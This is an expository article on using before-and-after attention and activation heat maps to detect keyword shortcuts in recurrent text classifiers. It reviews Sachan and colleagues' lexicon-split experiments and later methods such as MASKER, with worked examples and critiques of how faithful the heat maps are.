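# Attention heat maps as a test for keyword-based errors in recurrent text classifiers

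## What does it mean for a recurrent classifier to go by keywords?

A text classifier assigns a document to one class from a fixed list, for instance a news story to Sports or Business. A recurrent text classifier uses a recurrent encoder, a neural network that reads the text word by word and carries a running state from each word to the next. It can misclassify a document by relying on a few words typical of some class and giving the rest too little weight. One way to look for this error is to shade each word by a number computed inside the network, hide the class-typical words, shade the text again and compare the two pictures. *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers* (Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov, 2018) introduced this comparison.

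Suppose a classifier sorts news into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, and receives this invented story:

> The maker of football boots cut its profit forecast on Tuesday, and its shares fell 9 percent.

The right answer is Business, but the classifier outputs Sports. Replacing "football" with "hiking" changes the output to Business, so the error depends on that one word.

A classifier can use the word "football" in different ways when it labels a business story about a maker of football boots. It may use the word alone, so that "football" adds the same support for Sports wherever it appears, and in this story that support outweighs everything else. It may use the word in its context, so that "football" adds a lot of support in a sentence about a goalkeeper but little between "maker of" and "boots". Or it may ignore the word and rely on context such as "profit forecast" and "shares fell",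 in which case it would give the same answer if "football" were replaced with a blank.

Swapping the word changed the output, so the classifier was not using context alone, at least for this story. The swap does not show whether it used the word by itself or together with its context. A classifier that takes account of neighbouring words may still have learned that "football boots" appears mostly in match reports, and it would make the same error here. Telling the two apart requires checking how the word affects the output in many different sentences.

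*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities to define how a word relates to a label y. The probability of necessity applies to a document that contains the word and has label y. It is the chance that the correct label would change if another fitting word replaced that one. The probability of sufficiency applies to a document that lacks the word and has some other label. It is the chance that putting the word in would make y the correct label. Both probabilities concern the correct label, not the model's output.

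In the boot story, "football" is not necessary for the label Business, because a boot maker's profit warning is business news whatever the boots are for. In "The football season opens on Saturday", the word is necessary for Sports because replacing it with "opera" would change the correct label, so a competent classifier has to use it. Joshi and colleagues conclude that depending on a necessary word is a fault only when the model neglects the other words that combine with it. A prediction that flips when a necessary word is removed is therefore not evidence of a bad model.

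Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) set a stricter standard in *Competency Problems*. They hold that in language-understanding tasks no single word should carry any information about the label, which makes every simple correlation between a word and a class spurious. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews, which can also be negated or used sarcastically. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) points out that this position gives all correlations between single words and labels the same status. That is hard to accept for sorting news by topic, because "football" is real evidence for Sports. Gardner and colleagues grant that such evidence is useful when the aim is accurate sorting rather than a test of understanding.

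A label-specific keyword is a word or phrase whose presence strongly predicts one class in the training data. In the abstracts of scientific papers that Sachan and colleagues collected, "recommender systems" indicates information retrieval and "motion planning" indicates robotics. A keyword shortcut is a property of the model rather than the data. It is a learned rule that ties a class to particular words regardless of their context.

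A dataset can be full of label-specific keywords without the model having learned to use them as shortcuts. In MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, "never" is associated with the contradiction label at an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that this figure does not show whether a model trained on the pairs relies on the word. When they edited suspect patterns out of the text and measured the change in the output, they confirmed nine of ten patterns for the BERT model and six for RoBERTa, but none on sentiment data.

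### From words to a class

A network computes with numbers, so the first step replaces each word with a word vector, a list of numbers that represents it. Sachan and colleagues used 300 numbers per word. Training on a large body of text gives words of similar meaning similar vectors, so a classifier can respond sensibly to a word that rarely appears in its own training documents.

The recurrent encoder then goes through the text from left to right. Write x_t for the vector of the word at position t. At each position the encoder computes a new hidden state, also a list of numbers, from the current word and the previous state:

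h_t = f(x_t, h_(t-1))

The starting state h_0 is all zeros. The function f is the same at every position, and training sets its parameters. LSTM and GRU are two widely used designs for f, which differ in how they control what the state keeps and drops. In the boot story, the state at "football" reflects "The maker of" as well as "football" itself, but contains nothing yet about "boots".

A bidirectional encoder closes that gap by running a second recurrent network from the last word back to the first and joining the two states at each position into one longer list. If both networks are LSTMs, the encoder is called a BiLSTM. Its state at "football" can carry information from "boots", and even from "shares fell" at the far end of the sentence. A number computed from the hidden state at one word therefore also depends on other words in the sentence.

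The boot story has seventeen words and so yields seventeen hidden states, while the final step needs a single vector. Pooling turns the many into one. The simplest form keeps only the last state, or in a BiLSTM the final state of each direction. Max pooling looks at each coordinate of the hidden states separately and keeps the largest value found at any position, so that different coordinates of the pooled vector can come from different words. Attention takes a weighted sum. In the common version that Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, describe, the model compares each hidden state with a learned vector q and turns the results into non-negative attention weights that sum to 1:

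α_t = exp(h_t · q) / Σ_j exp(h_j · q), and s = Σ_t α_t h_t

Here s is the pooled vector, and α_t is the share with which the hidden state at position t enters it.

The choice of pooling affects how much a keyword can influence the classification. Maini and colleagues found that in a BiLSTM without pooling, the correction signal reaching the middle of a film review early in training shrinks to the order of 10⁻⁶, so the network learns mainly from the two ends. When they surrounded test reviews with random Wikipedia sentences, that network's accuracy fell sharply, while networks with max pooling or attention held up much better. A keyword in the middle of a long document may therefore have little effect in a classifier that uses only the final states. With max pooling, a single word anywhere in the document can set a coordinate of the pooled vector, and with attention it can receive most of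 the weight.

The last step computes one score per class, y = Ws + b. Each row of the matrix W belongs to one class, and that class's score is high when the pooled vector s points in the same direction as the row. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

This design allows the encoder to treat each word separately but doesn't force it to. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) studied what trained networks do in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*. They began with a toy language that has one evidence word per class and one neutral word, and labelled each text by the evidence word it contains most often. With three classes, more than 97 percent of the variation in the hidden states lay in a plane, where the states filled a triangle with one corner per class. Each evidence word moved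 the state towards its class's corner by about the same amount wherever it came in the text, while the neutral word barely moved it.

Networks trained on real news stories showed the same pattern less neatly. Most words had little effect, but "football" pushed the state strongly towards Sports. The push was nearly the same whatever the state was beforehand, so word order had little influence on the output. In the boot story, "football" would push one way, "profit" and "shares" would push the other, and the larger sum would decide the label. So in practice, a classifier that uses the word "football" alone still registers the context words, but they don't change what "football" contributes.

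Recurrent sentiment classifiers can also use the context around keywords. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. The word "not" shifted its hidden state into a region where positive words counted as less positive and negative words as less negative, and the shift faded over the next five to ten words. Yet when they shuffled the words of the test reviews, accuracy fell by only about 4 percent, to near that of a model that ignores word order, so the network could get most of its correct classifications without using word order.

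Transformers, which process all positions in parallel and are usually pre-trained on large amounts of text, now lead most comparisons. In *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026), a pre-trained transformer classified sentiment best and an LSTM trained on limited data trailed. Recurrent encoders are still used in smaller settings. In *Benchmarking PyCaret AutoML Against BiLSTM for Fine-Grained Emotion Classification* (2026), a BiLSTM reached 89 percent, against 87 for a transformer without pre-training. In *Bi-Attention HateXplain*, Tchuente Mondjo (2026) chose a bidirectional recurrent network for hate-speech detection, judging it easier to explain than a large language model. Recurrent networks have also returned at scale. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained adapted LSTM and GRU language models with 7 billion parameters.

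### Why training favours keyword shortcuts

Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss over the training documents. The usual loss for one document is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 of every 100 training stories containing "football" belong to Sports and the other five are spread evenly over the remaining three classes. A network that gives all four classes equal probability has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, on each story. If it learns to give Sports a probability of 0.95 whenever "football" appears and to split the rest evenly, its loss is 0.05 on each of the 95 Sports stories and 4.09 on each of the other five, for an average of 0.25.

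One crude rule has removed more than four fifths of the loss on these stories, but it misclassifies five of them, including the boot maker's profit warning. Getting those five right as well would take a subtler rule and reduce the average loss by at most another 0.25. In a similar case, Sachan and colleagues' networks fitted a set of film reviews within one or two passes through the data, then did poorly on test reviews that shared no keywords with that set. The researchers inferred that the networks had memorised the keywords.

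An ordinary test set does not expose the rule, because developers normally split one collection at random into training and test documents, and "football" predicts Sports equally well in both. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with each shape always in the same corners of the image. The network did very well on new pictures of that kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes switched places, because it had learned their location.

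More data from the same source will not help either. Gardner and colleagues show why with a simple model of how people collect examples. Suppose "amazing" is actually equally common in positive and negative reviews, but a collector who draws a negative review containing it discards that review with probability r and draws again. The positive share of the collected reviews containing the word is then 1/(2 − r), which is one half when r = 0 and two thirds when r = 0.5. A bigger dataset gives a more precise estimate of this share but does not bring it closer to one half.

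Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, measured the damage on AG News, a collection of articles in the same four classes as the invented story. They corrupted a fifth of the labels to make the article's own wording a weaker guide, then planted tokens that matched the article's class 70 percent of the time in one half of the training data and 90 percent in the other. Standard training reached 81.0 percent accuracy on held-out articles with the same planted pattern, but accuracy fell to 41.7 percent when the tokens always pointed to a wrong class. In a milder variant, where the correlation came from choosing which articles to keep, accuracy fell from 92.6 to 75.6 percent. The classifier was a single trainable layer on top of a fixed transformer, so the drops may differ in size for a recurrent encoder. The cause is the same for both, because training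 minimises average loss using whatever cue is available.

### Heat maps and two standards for an explanation

Test accuracy doesn't reveal the shortcut, so people look for it in how the model handles single documents. A heat map shades each word of a text according to a number computed from the model, such as the size of a hidden state or an attention weight. Masking replaces a word with a placeholder, which removes the word from the model's input. For the boot story, one would draw a heat map, mask "football", run the classifier again and draw a second heat map.

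*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output. The paper treats a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more to the decision than others. If the first map shows "football" in the darkest shade beside the wrong answer Sports, most readers would take that as the explanation because it looks sensible, but it may be false.

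Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every map would misrepresent what the model had done. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Anyone who suspects a keyword shortcut is badly placed to judge a heat map by eye, because they already expect to see "football" shaded dark.

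Training can also make attention maps more plausible directly. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) trained BiLSTM classifiers with an added loss term that pulled their attention towards words that human annotators had highlighted. On hate-speech posts and restaurant reviews, the maps resembled the human highlighting more closely, and classification performance held steady. The resemblance came from the added term, so it is not by itself evidence that the highlighted words decided the output.

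Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness judged by degree. They do not expect any explanation method to be faithful on every input, since an explanation loses information by simplifying the model. A method might be faithful enough to use for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or for some documents but not others given to the same model.

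## What have before-and-after heat maps been used to show?

Sachan and colleagues introduced the comparison in 2018 with a single figure, which covers one scientific abstract. Most of the paper's argument relies on the experiment that the figure accompanies, which used about 3.7 million documents.

The researchers doubted the usual argument for neural text classifiers, that they work out what a document means from the meanings of its parts. They suspected that the networks mostly spot key phrases. A random split would leave the same phrases in both the training and test sets, so they built test sets that lack the training keywords. They also had a practical reason for doing this. Scientists coin new terms for their discoveries, and a classifier should still be able to use the rest of the text to file their papers under the right subject.

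### How the lexicon split works

Sachan and colleagues used three collections. Arxiv abstracts holds the titles and abstracts of more than a million scientific papers in 127 subject categories. IMDB reviews holds more than 2.5 million film reviews, grouped by the reviewer's rating out of ten into five classes from most negative to most positive. ACL IMDB is an older, much smaller set of about 50,000 film reviews, each either positive or negative. The researchers divided each collection twice, once at random and once using a lexicon split, in which training and test documents share no label-specific keywords.

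To find the keywords, they counted every run of one to five words and weighted the counts by tf-idf, a formula that gives more weight to phrases that are frequent in one document but rare in the collection. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each phrase a weight for each class and adds up the evidence as if phrases occurred independently. They divided each phrase's weights by its lowest weight in any class to identify phrases linked much more strongly to one class than another. They kept the top phrases for each class, starting with 150 per class for the scientific abstracts and 1,500 for the reviews. They also tried logistic regression and support vector machines, but naive Bayes produced the most varied list.

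For each class, they then drew a graph that links every keyword to the documents containing it. Documents belong to the same connected component if a path of links joins them. Suppose the robotics class has six abstracts, A to F. "Motion planning" occurs in A and B, "humanoid robot" occurs in B and C, "multi robot" occurs in D and E, and F contains no keyword. B shares a keyword with both A and C, so A, B and C form one component. D and E form another, and F is a component by itself.

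The largest component becomes the training set and the rest becomes the test set. If a classifier is trained on A, B and C, "multi robot" does not appear in its training data and "motion planning" does not appear in the test documents. Most ordinary words still appear in both sets. If the test set is too small, the researchers shorten the keyword lists, which breaks the graph into more pieces, and repeat the split. On the scientific abstracts, this produced 668,000 training and 438,000 test documents.

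Researchers had already used stricter splits for hypernymy detection, the task of deciding whether one word names a kind of another, such as "cat" and "animal". *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) includes a lexical split whose training, validation and test sets share no words. Removing every pair whose two words fell in different sets cut the data from 70,679 word pairs to 28,295. The validation set needed its own vocabulary too, because tuning a model's settings on words from the training data favours memorisation. *RankAlign* (2025), a paper on large language models, uses a graph-partitioning algorithm to build a similar split for the same task, with 2,676 training pairs and only 419 test pairs. Sachan and colleagues separated only the keywords, so they could keep nearly all their documents.

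### Two ways to train against keywords

Sachan and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem. Their first method, anonymization, searches for keywords again, but only in the training documents, because a developer would not have the test documents in advance. It then replaces one randomly chosen word in each occurrence of a keyword phrase with the placeholder "ANON", so "recommender systems" becomes either "ANON systems" or "recommender ANON". During training, each occurrence of the placeholder receives a random word vector, so the network cannot learn a stable meaning for it and has to rely more on other words.

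Their second method, adaptive word dropout, needs no list of keywords. At each training step, the network computes a gradient for each word vector, which gives the direction and size of the change that would affect the loss most. Sachan and colleagues observed that keywords tend to have larger gradients than other words. They therefore kept a running average of the gradient's length for every word w. If g_i(w) is the gradient at step i and n is the number of steps so far, the average is

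A(w) = (1/n) Σ_i ‖g_i(w)‖

and the probability of dropping the word from the input is

P(w) = 1 − √(t / A(w))

where t is a constant, typically 0.001 or 0.0001. With t at 0.0001, a word whose average is 0.01 disappears 90 percent of the time, and a word whose average is 0.0004 disappears half the time. A word with an average of 0.0001 always stays.

The average identifies keywords imperfectly. A word's gradient is zero at any training step where the batch doesn't contain it, so rare words get low averages even if they matter a great deal when they occur. The researchers also combined this method with a second kind of dropout on the word vectors, and their results do not separate the effects of the two.

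### What happened to accuracy

The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the classifiers on the test documents. Logistic regression works from counts of words and phrases. Deep Sets passes each word vector through a small network separately and then applies max pooling, so it has no access to word order. The BiLSTM also uses max pooling.

| Classifier | Arxiv abstracts, random | Arxiv abstracts, lexicon | IMDB reviews, random | IMDB reviews, lexicon | ACL IMDB, random | ACL IMDB, lexicon |
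|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65.2 | 40.6 | 60.0 | 41.9 | 90.5 | 80.6 |
| Deep Sets | 55.7 | 37.9 | 52.0 | 46.8 | 88.2 | 79.6 |
| BiLSTM | 67.8 | 46.5 | 64.8 | 48.9 | 91.4 | 83.1 |
| BiLSTM with anonymization | 67.5 | 48.7 | 62.8 | 51.4 | 89.7 | 84.1 |
| BiLSTM with adaptive word dropout | 67.2 | 49.1 | 64.0 | 52.6 | 91.2 | 86.0 |

The plain BiLSTM scored lower on the lexicon split than on the random split, by 21.3 points for the scientific abstracts, 15.9 for IMDB reviews and 8.3 for ACL IMDB. The paper gives the gap for IMDB reviews as 18.9, which is a subtraction error. A shorter version of the paper lists the two accuracies as 64.80 and 48.92, which also gives 15.9.

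Logistic regression lost 24.6, 18.1 and 9.9 points on the same three collections. The BiLSTM lost nearly as much, even though it can use word order across a whole document and logistic regression only registers which phrases occur. This is the paper's best evidence that the BiLSTM depended on keywords in much the same way.

Anonymization raised the BiLSTM's accuracy on all three lexicon splits and lowered it on all three random splits, so the narrower gap between them is only partly an improvement. On ACL IMDB, the gap shrank by 2.7 points, from 8.3 to 5.6, but 1.7 of those points came from lower accuracy on the random split. This loss makes sense because a keyword is useful evidence when the test documents also contain it. Adaptive word dropout was more accurate than anonymization on every lexicon split and lowered accuracy on the random splits by at most 0.8 points.

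Sachan and colleagues also treated the lexicon split as a case of domain adaptation, in which a model is applied to data unlike its training data. They trained a BiLSTM so that its document vectors would not reveal whether a document came from the training or the test set. It was less accurate than the plain BiLSTM on all three lexicon splits, and a version with further training tasks did even worse. The researchers did little tuning and reported one figure per model, without the variation across repeated training runs, so a gain of one point on ACL IMDB could be partly due to chance.

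### Does the gap measure reliance on keywords?

Sachan and colleagues attribute the gap to memorised keywords. If that were the whole explanation, a method that stops the memorising should close most of the gap. Anonymization recovered only 2.2 of the 21.3 points lost on the scientific abstracts, 2.5 of 15.9 on IMDB reviews and 1.0 of 8.3 on ACL IMDB, or between a tenth and a sixth of the loss. Anonymization may be too mild to stop the memorising fully, because it hides only one word of a phrase, and a network can still learn that "ANON systems" suggests information retrieval. But adaptive word dropout, the more effective method, recovered about a third of the loss at best.

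Some of the remaining gap probably comes from a change of subject matter. In computer vision, the training keywords include "image segmentation" and "super resolution", while the test keywords include "pose estimation" and "optical flow". In artificial intelligence, "reinforcement learning" is a training keyword and "Bayesian networks" is a test keyword. Papers on these different topics also differ in their methods, applications and much of their other vocabulary, so even a classifier that used context very well would have been trained on less text resembling an optical-flow paper. This is less of a problem for the film reviews, because "fantastic movie" and "very impressive movie" can describe the same film.

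The procedure also makes the test documents different in other ways. A document without any listed keyword forms its own component and so goes into the test set, like abstract F in the invented example. Such documents are probably hard for any classifier. Long documents are more likely to contain several keywords and join the largest component. Consistent with this, training abstracts average 162 words and test abstracts 140, while IMDB reviews average 299 words in the training set and 252 in the test set. In the random splits of these two collections, the training and test averages differ by at most three words.

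Having a separate graph for each class may cause a further problem. If each graph contains only documents of its own class, which is unclear from the description, a test keyword for one class can still occur in the training documents of another. For example, "social networks" is a test keyword for information retrieval. A classifier trained on papers where the phrase appeared only in some other category would have learned to treat it as evidence for the wrong class.

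The gap could also understate a network's reliance on keywords, because Sachan and colleagues trained their word vectors on the training and test documents together. A phrase that the classifier never saw in training could still have vectors close to those of familiar keywords, as "outstanding" may be close to "amazing". A network that goes purely by keywords could then get many test reviews right.

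The results for Deep Sets are the clearest sign that the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much a model depends on keywords. Deep Sets uses only separate words and ignores their order, yet on IMDB reviews it lost only 5.2 points, against 15.9 for the BiLSTM. If the gap measured dependence on keywords, the BiLSTM would be three times as dependent on them as Deep Sets. A simpler explanation is that Deep Sets had less accuracy to lose, since it reached only 52.0 percent on the random split. On the lexicon split, the BiLSTM was still the more accurate of the two. So the experiment gives good reason to think that keywords matter a lot to these networks, but it doesn't show what share of the gap is due to them.

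### One abstract, shaded twice

The heat maps are meant to show the classifier's reliance on keywords. The example text comes from *Chemical probes of turbulence in the diffuse medium* (Godard, Falgarone and Pineau des Forêts, 2014), a paper about how turbulence in the thin gas between stars helps molecules form. It is labeled astro-ph.GA, the category for the astrophysics of galaxies. The classifier gets the category wrong when the text is unmasked, as shown in the first heat map, but gets it right when some words are anonymized, as shown in the second. Sachan and colleagues describe the first prediction as keyword-based and say that the network also attends to context words in the second case.

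Comparing the masked text with the original shows what the network lost. Four words became "ANON":

- "small", before "molecules"
- "diffuse", before "interstellar medium"
- "disk", after "inner Galactic"
- "cascade", after "turbulent"

This fits the rule of replacing one word in each keyword phrase, but it leaves many keywords in place. The masked text still contains "interstellar medium", "galactic", "solar neighbourhood" and "cosmic rays", and "diffuse" remains in the title and before "gas". "Galactic" and "interstellar medium" are very strong clues to a category about galaxies. A classifier that only added up keywords could have labelled the masked version correctly, so the correct answer is weak evidence that the network had begun to use context.

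The wrong answer is harder still to interpret because Sachan and colleagues do not name the category that the classifier chose. In the boot story, "football" is suspect because the classifier wrongly chose Sports. Here, readers cannot check whether the shaded words are typical of the chosen category. "Chemical" and "turbulence" in the title might have led the classifier to choose chemistry or fluid dynamics, but both words remain in the masked version.

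It is also unclear what the colours stand for. The pictures are captioned as an attention heat map showing hidden state activations, but the paper's BiLSTM uses max pooling and has no attention layer, so the colours cannot be attention weights in the usual sense. The caption in the shorter version of the paper names the max-pooling BiLSTM. A hidden state is hundreds of numbers, and neither version explains how the researchers turned them into one shade per word. The two pictures may also differ in more than the four masked words, because anonymization involves retraining the network.

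The researchers also do not explain how they picked this abstract. On the lexicon split, anonymization raised accuracy by 2.2 points on 438,000 test abstracts, a net gain of roughly 9,600 correct labels. Thousands of abstracts must have gone from wrong to right, and thousands more may have gone from right to wrong. On the random split, more abstracts went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A heat map of an abstract that went from right to wrong would have been just as genuine and would have suggested the opposite lesson. However, Sachan and colleagues offer the figure as a qualitative illustration and do not claim that it is typical.

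### Attention pictures in later training methods

Later researchers developed other ways to change how classifiers learn from keywords, and also used attention to illustrate the results. *MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) used BERT and two related transformers. *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification* (Feng, Lin and Ma, 2023) adjusted the attention of a BiLSTM and several transformers. *The Efficiency of Pre-training with Objective Masking in Pseudo Labeling* (Hatefi, Vu and colleagues, 2025) gave BERT an extra round of pre-training. All three groups used masking or noise during training, but their illustrations compare differently trained models on texts with no words masked.

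| Work | Model in the pictures | What the pictures show | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sachan and colleagues | BiLSTM with max pooling | One abstract, before and after anonymization | Accuracy on random and lexicon splits |
| Moon and colleagues | BERT | No shaded texts, only lists of the ten words with most attention | Detection of texts from outside the training data; accuracy on a new source |
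| Feng and colleagues | Not named in the discussion | Five sentences from film reviews | Accuracy on ten datasets |
| Hatefi and colleagues | Classifiers built on BERT | Four short texts, each under three models | Accuracy on news, questions and medical abstracts |

Moon and colleagues, like the 2018 paper, address classifiers that rely on keywords. A classifier that has learned to associate the word "Apple" with the company may accept a sentence about eating an apple and miss one about Tim Cook, the company's chief executive at the time, that doesn't name the company. Moon and colleagues believed they were the first to identify reliance on keywords as a shortcut in text classification, and they do not cite Sachan and colleagues.

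Their method first trains a model in the ordinary way and adds up the attention each word receives across the training documents. The words with the highest totals become the keywords, ten times as many as there are classes. A new model then trains with two additional loss terms:

L = L_class + λ₁ L_restore + λ₂ L_uncertain

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ are small constants. For L_restore, the method hides each keyword with probability 0.5 and trains the model to restore it from the surrounding words. For L_uncertain, the method hides each of the other words with probability 0.9, leaving little but the keywords, and penalizes the model unless it spreads its probability evenly over the classes. Moon and colleagues also tried training the classifier on documents with masked keywords, which is close to anonymization, and found that it worked less well than making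 the model restore them.

Two tests measured the effect. In the first, BERT was trained to sort newsgroup posts and then given a mixture of newsgroup posts and film-review sentences from SST-2. A good classifier should be less confident about the film sentences. The chance that BERT was more confident about a random newsgroup post than about a random film sentence rose from 87.0 to 98.6 percent. In the second test, BERT was trained to classify sentiment in food reviews and then tested on film reviews. Its accuracy on food reviews stayed at 96.5 percent, while its accuracy on IMDB rose from 77.3 to 85.6 percent, which cut the gap between the two from 19.2 to 10.9 points. Accuracy on SST-2 rose from 67.6 to 80.0 percent according to the tables, although the running text gives the starting figure as 75.6. These gains are among the largest in the paper. When BERT was trained on IMDB and tested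 on food reviews, accuracy rose only from 92.9 to 93.6 percent.

A control experiment by Moon and colleagues complicates the explanation. They repeated the training with randomly chosen words in place of the keywords, using one extra loss term at a time. When models trained on food reviews were tested on SST-2, the matching model without either term reached 64.6 percent. The two terms gave 78.8 and 79.5 percent with random words, and 75.6 and 75.8 percent with the keywords chosen by attention. Only the combination of both terms with keywords reached 80.0 percent. Random words were therefore enough for most of the gain on this test. The choice of words mattered more when the model had to spot reviews from unfamiliar product categories. The model without either term scored 80.6 percent on that task, compared with 80.5 and 81.5 percent with random words and 83.3 and 82.6 percent with keywords.

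Two word lists accompany these figures. After training on food reviews, ordinary BERT gave high attention in SST-2 to words such as "moonlight", while the new model favoured sentiment words such as "astonishing". Moon and colleagues used attention both to choose the keywords for training and to display the outcome, so the second list, though it looks better, is not an independent check on the method. They also tried pushing the attention weights directly towards equality, which made ordinary models worse at classifying and at spotting unfamiliar texts, so a heat map that spreads its colour over more words does not necessarily belong to a better classifier.

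Feng and colleagues changed attention more directly. One of their models, a BiLSTM with an attention layer, is the most similar to the recurrent classifiers in the 2018 study. They argue that attention favours frequent words with a strong emotional tone. In their example, a review uses "better" and "free" sarcastically, and the model attends to those words, neglects "leave" and gets the sentiment wrong. Other researchers had estimated each word's importance by masking it and observing how the output changed. Feng and colleagues object that a text with a masked word is unlike anything in the training data, so they add noise to the word vectors instead.

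The idea is that an unimportant word can tolerate more noise. Each word i receives random noise of size σ_i. If h and y are the model's document vector and output without noise, and h′ and y′ are the same quantities with noise, the method looks for the noise sizes that minimise

‖h′ − h‖² + ‖y′ − y‖² − λ Σ_i log σ_i

The first two terms keep the document vector and the output close to their original values, while the last rewards adding as much noise as possible. The method gives each word the score 1 − σ_i / σ_max, where σ_i is the size of the noise added to that word and σ_max is the largest in the sentence. A softmax turns these scores into target attention weights, and the model is trained again with a penalty for attention weights that differ from these targets.

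Averaged over seven datasets, the attention BiLSTM's accuracy rose from 82.20 to 83.65 percent. BERT's rose from 91.71 to 92.55 percent, and the other full-size transformers gained around half a point each. Small versions of BERT and ELECTRA, another transformer, gained more (1.39 and 1.05 points). The BiLSTM also beat a version that takes its attention targets from masking on the two datasets where they can be compared, by 1.1 points on IMDB and 1.4 on SST-2.

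The heat maps show five SST-2 sentences, each of which, according to the discussion, went from a wrong label to a right one. In one, the retrained model gives more weight to "drowsy", a rare word that determines the sentence's sentiment. In another, weight moves from "between" to "romantic" and "doesn't". The sentiment of two sentences depends on "but", which the original model had ignored. If the heat maps come from the BiLSTM, they show five of at least 42 sentences that retraining corrected, because the model's accuracy on the 1,821 test sentences rose by 2.3 points. Feng and colleagues do not say how they chose the five sentences.

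The training targets also partly determine the shape of the new attention maps. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so after the softmax no word's target can be more than about 2.7 times another's. In a sentence of 19 words, the average for SST-2, the highest possible target is about 13 percent. A model trained towards such targets will tend to produce spread-out maps whether or not it has learned to use more of the sentence. The BiLSTMs that Nguyen and colleagues trained to match human highlighting have the same problem. The training improved accuracy, but that doesn't establish that "drowsy" or "but" decided the new predictions.

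Hatefi and colleagues wanted to make a model more responsive to topic words. They identified these words with a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They then gave BERT extra pre-training in restoring masked words, hiding 15 percent of each document and masking topic words first. Finally, they trained it to classify texts using a few labelled documents and many unlabelled ones. With ten labelled examples per class on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions with their answers, accuracy was 64.6 percent without the extra pre-training, 65.1 with random masking and 66.3 with topic-word masking. On AG News the three figures were 88.1, 88.0 and about 88.5. With 2,500 labelled examples per class, topic-word masking did no better than random masking on AG News.

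Citing *MASKER*, Hatefi and colleagues also asked whether the extra pre-training made the model take more account of context. They used only heat maps to answer this, and did not repeat Moon and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar data. Each word's colour shows the average attention it receives from the other words. From the texts that the topic-word model had classified correctly, they kept 20 with low predicted probabilities. They then looked among these for texts that both other models had got wrong, and the paper prints four of them. Because of this selection, the topic-word model is right and the other two are wrong in every picture, and any text on which the extra pre-training did harm is left out.

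One of the four examples is a question about where to find a cheap steel gun safe. The model without extra pre-training classified it as Politics & Government, the random-masking model as Business & Finance, and the topic-word model as Sports, which is correct. Hatefi and colleagues say the topic-word model took account of "safe". But all three models gave "gun" the most attention, so the attention on "gun" cannot explain why their answers differ. Another example is about how companies and investors will fare if a storm does moderate damage. The topic-word model correctly chose Business while the others chose Sci/Tech, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model considers keywords in their context. But "companies" and "investors" are typical business words, so a model that relied on those two words alone would have given the same answer.

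## What do the colours in a heat map measure?

Several methods can reduce a hidden state to one shade per word, and they can give the darkest shade to different words. The following invented example is small enough to check by hand.

A classifier reads the headline "Football profits fall" and has to choose between Sports and Business. Its hidden states have only four numbers, or coordinates, each:

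- "Football": (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3)
- "profits": (0.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1)
- "fall": (0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4)

Max pooling keeps the largest value of each coordinate, which gives the pooled vector (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4). The class weights are (3, 0, 0, 1) for Sports and (0, 2, 1, 0) for Business. Sports scores 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.4 = 3.1 and Business scores 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.7 = 2.3, so the classifier wrongly outputs Sports. Of the 3.1 points, 2.7 come from the state at "Football", 0.4 from the state at "fall", and none from the state at "profits".

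### Activations and max-pooling counts

The simplest map follows one coordinate through the text. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, drew such maps for LSTMs that they had trained to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. An LSTM keeps a memory vector c_t alongside its hidden state h_t and updates both at every step:

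c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t, and h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here g_t is new content and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gates f_t, i_t and o_t hold numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory the network keeps, how much new content it adds, and how much of the result it releases into the hidden state. Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character by the tanh of a single coordinate of c, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One coordinate switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for as long as 230 characters, even though training had passed error signals back over only 100. Another started high at the start of each line and fell with every character until the line ended.

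Those coordinates are easy to interpret but unusual. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, a tool for exploring hidden states, and rarely found single coordinates with a clear meaning in text, apart from a few for quotes, brackets and commas. A topic classifier may have no coordinate that stands for football. The colour also leaves out the output gate o_t. A character can be deep blue while the gate is nearly closed and almost none of that memory reaches the rest of the network. Strobelt and colleagues use "hidden states" for both the memory and the hidden state, so readers can't always tell from a caption with that phrase what the colours show.

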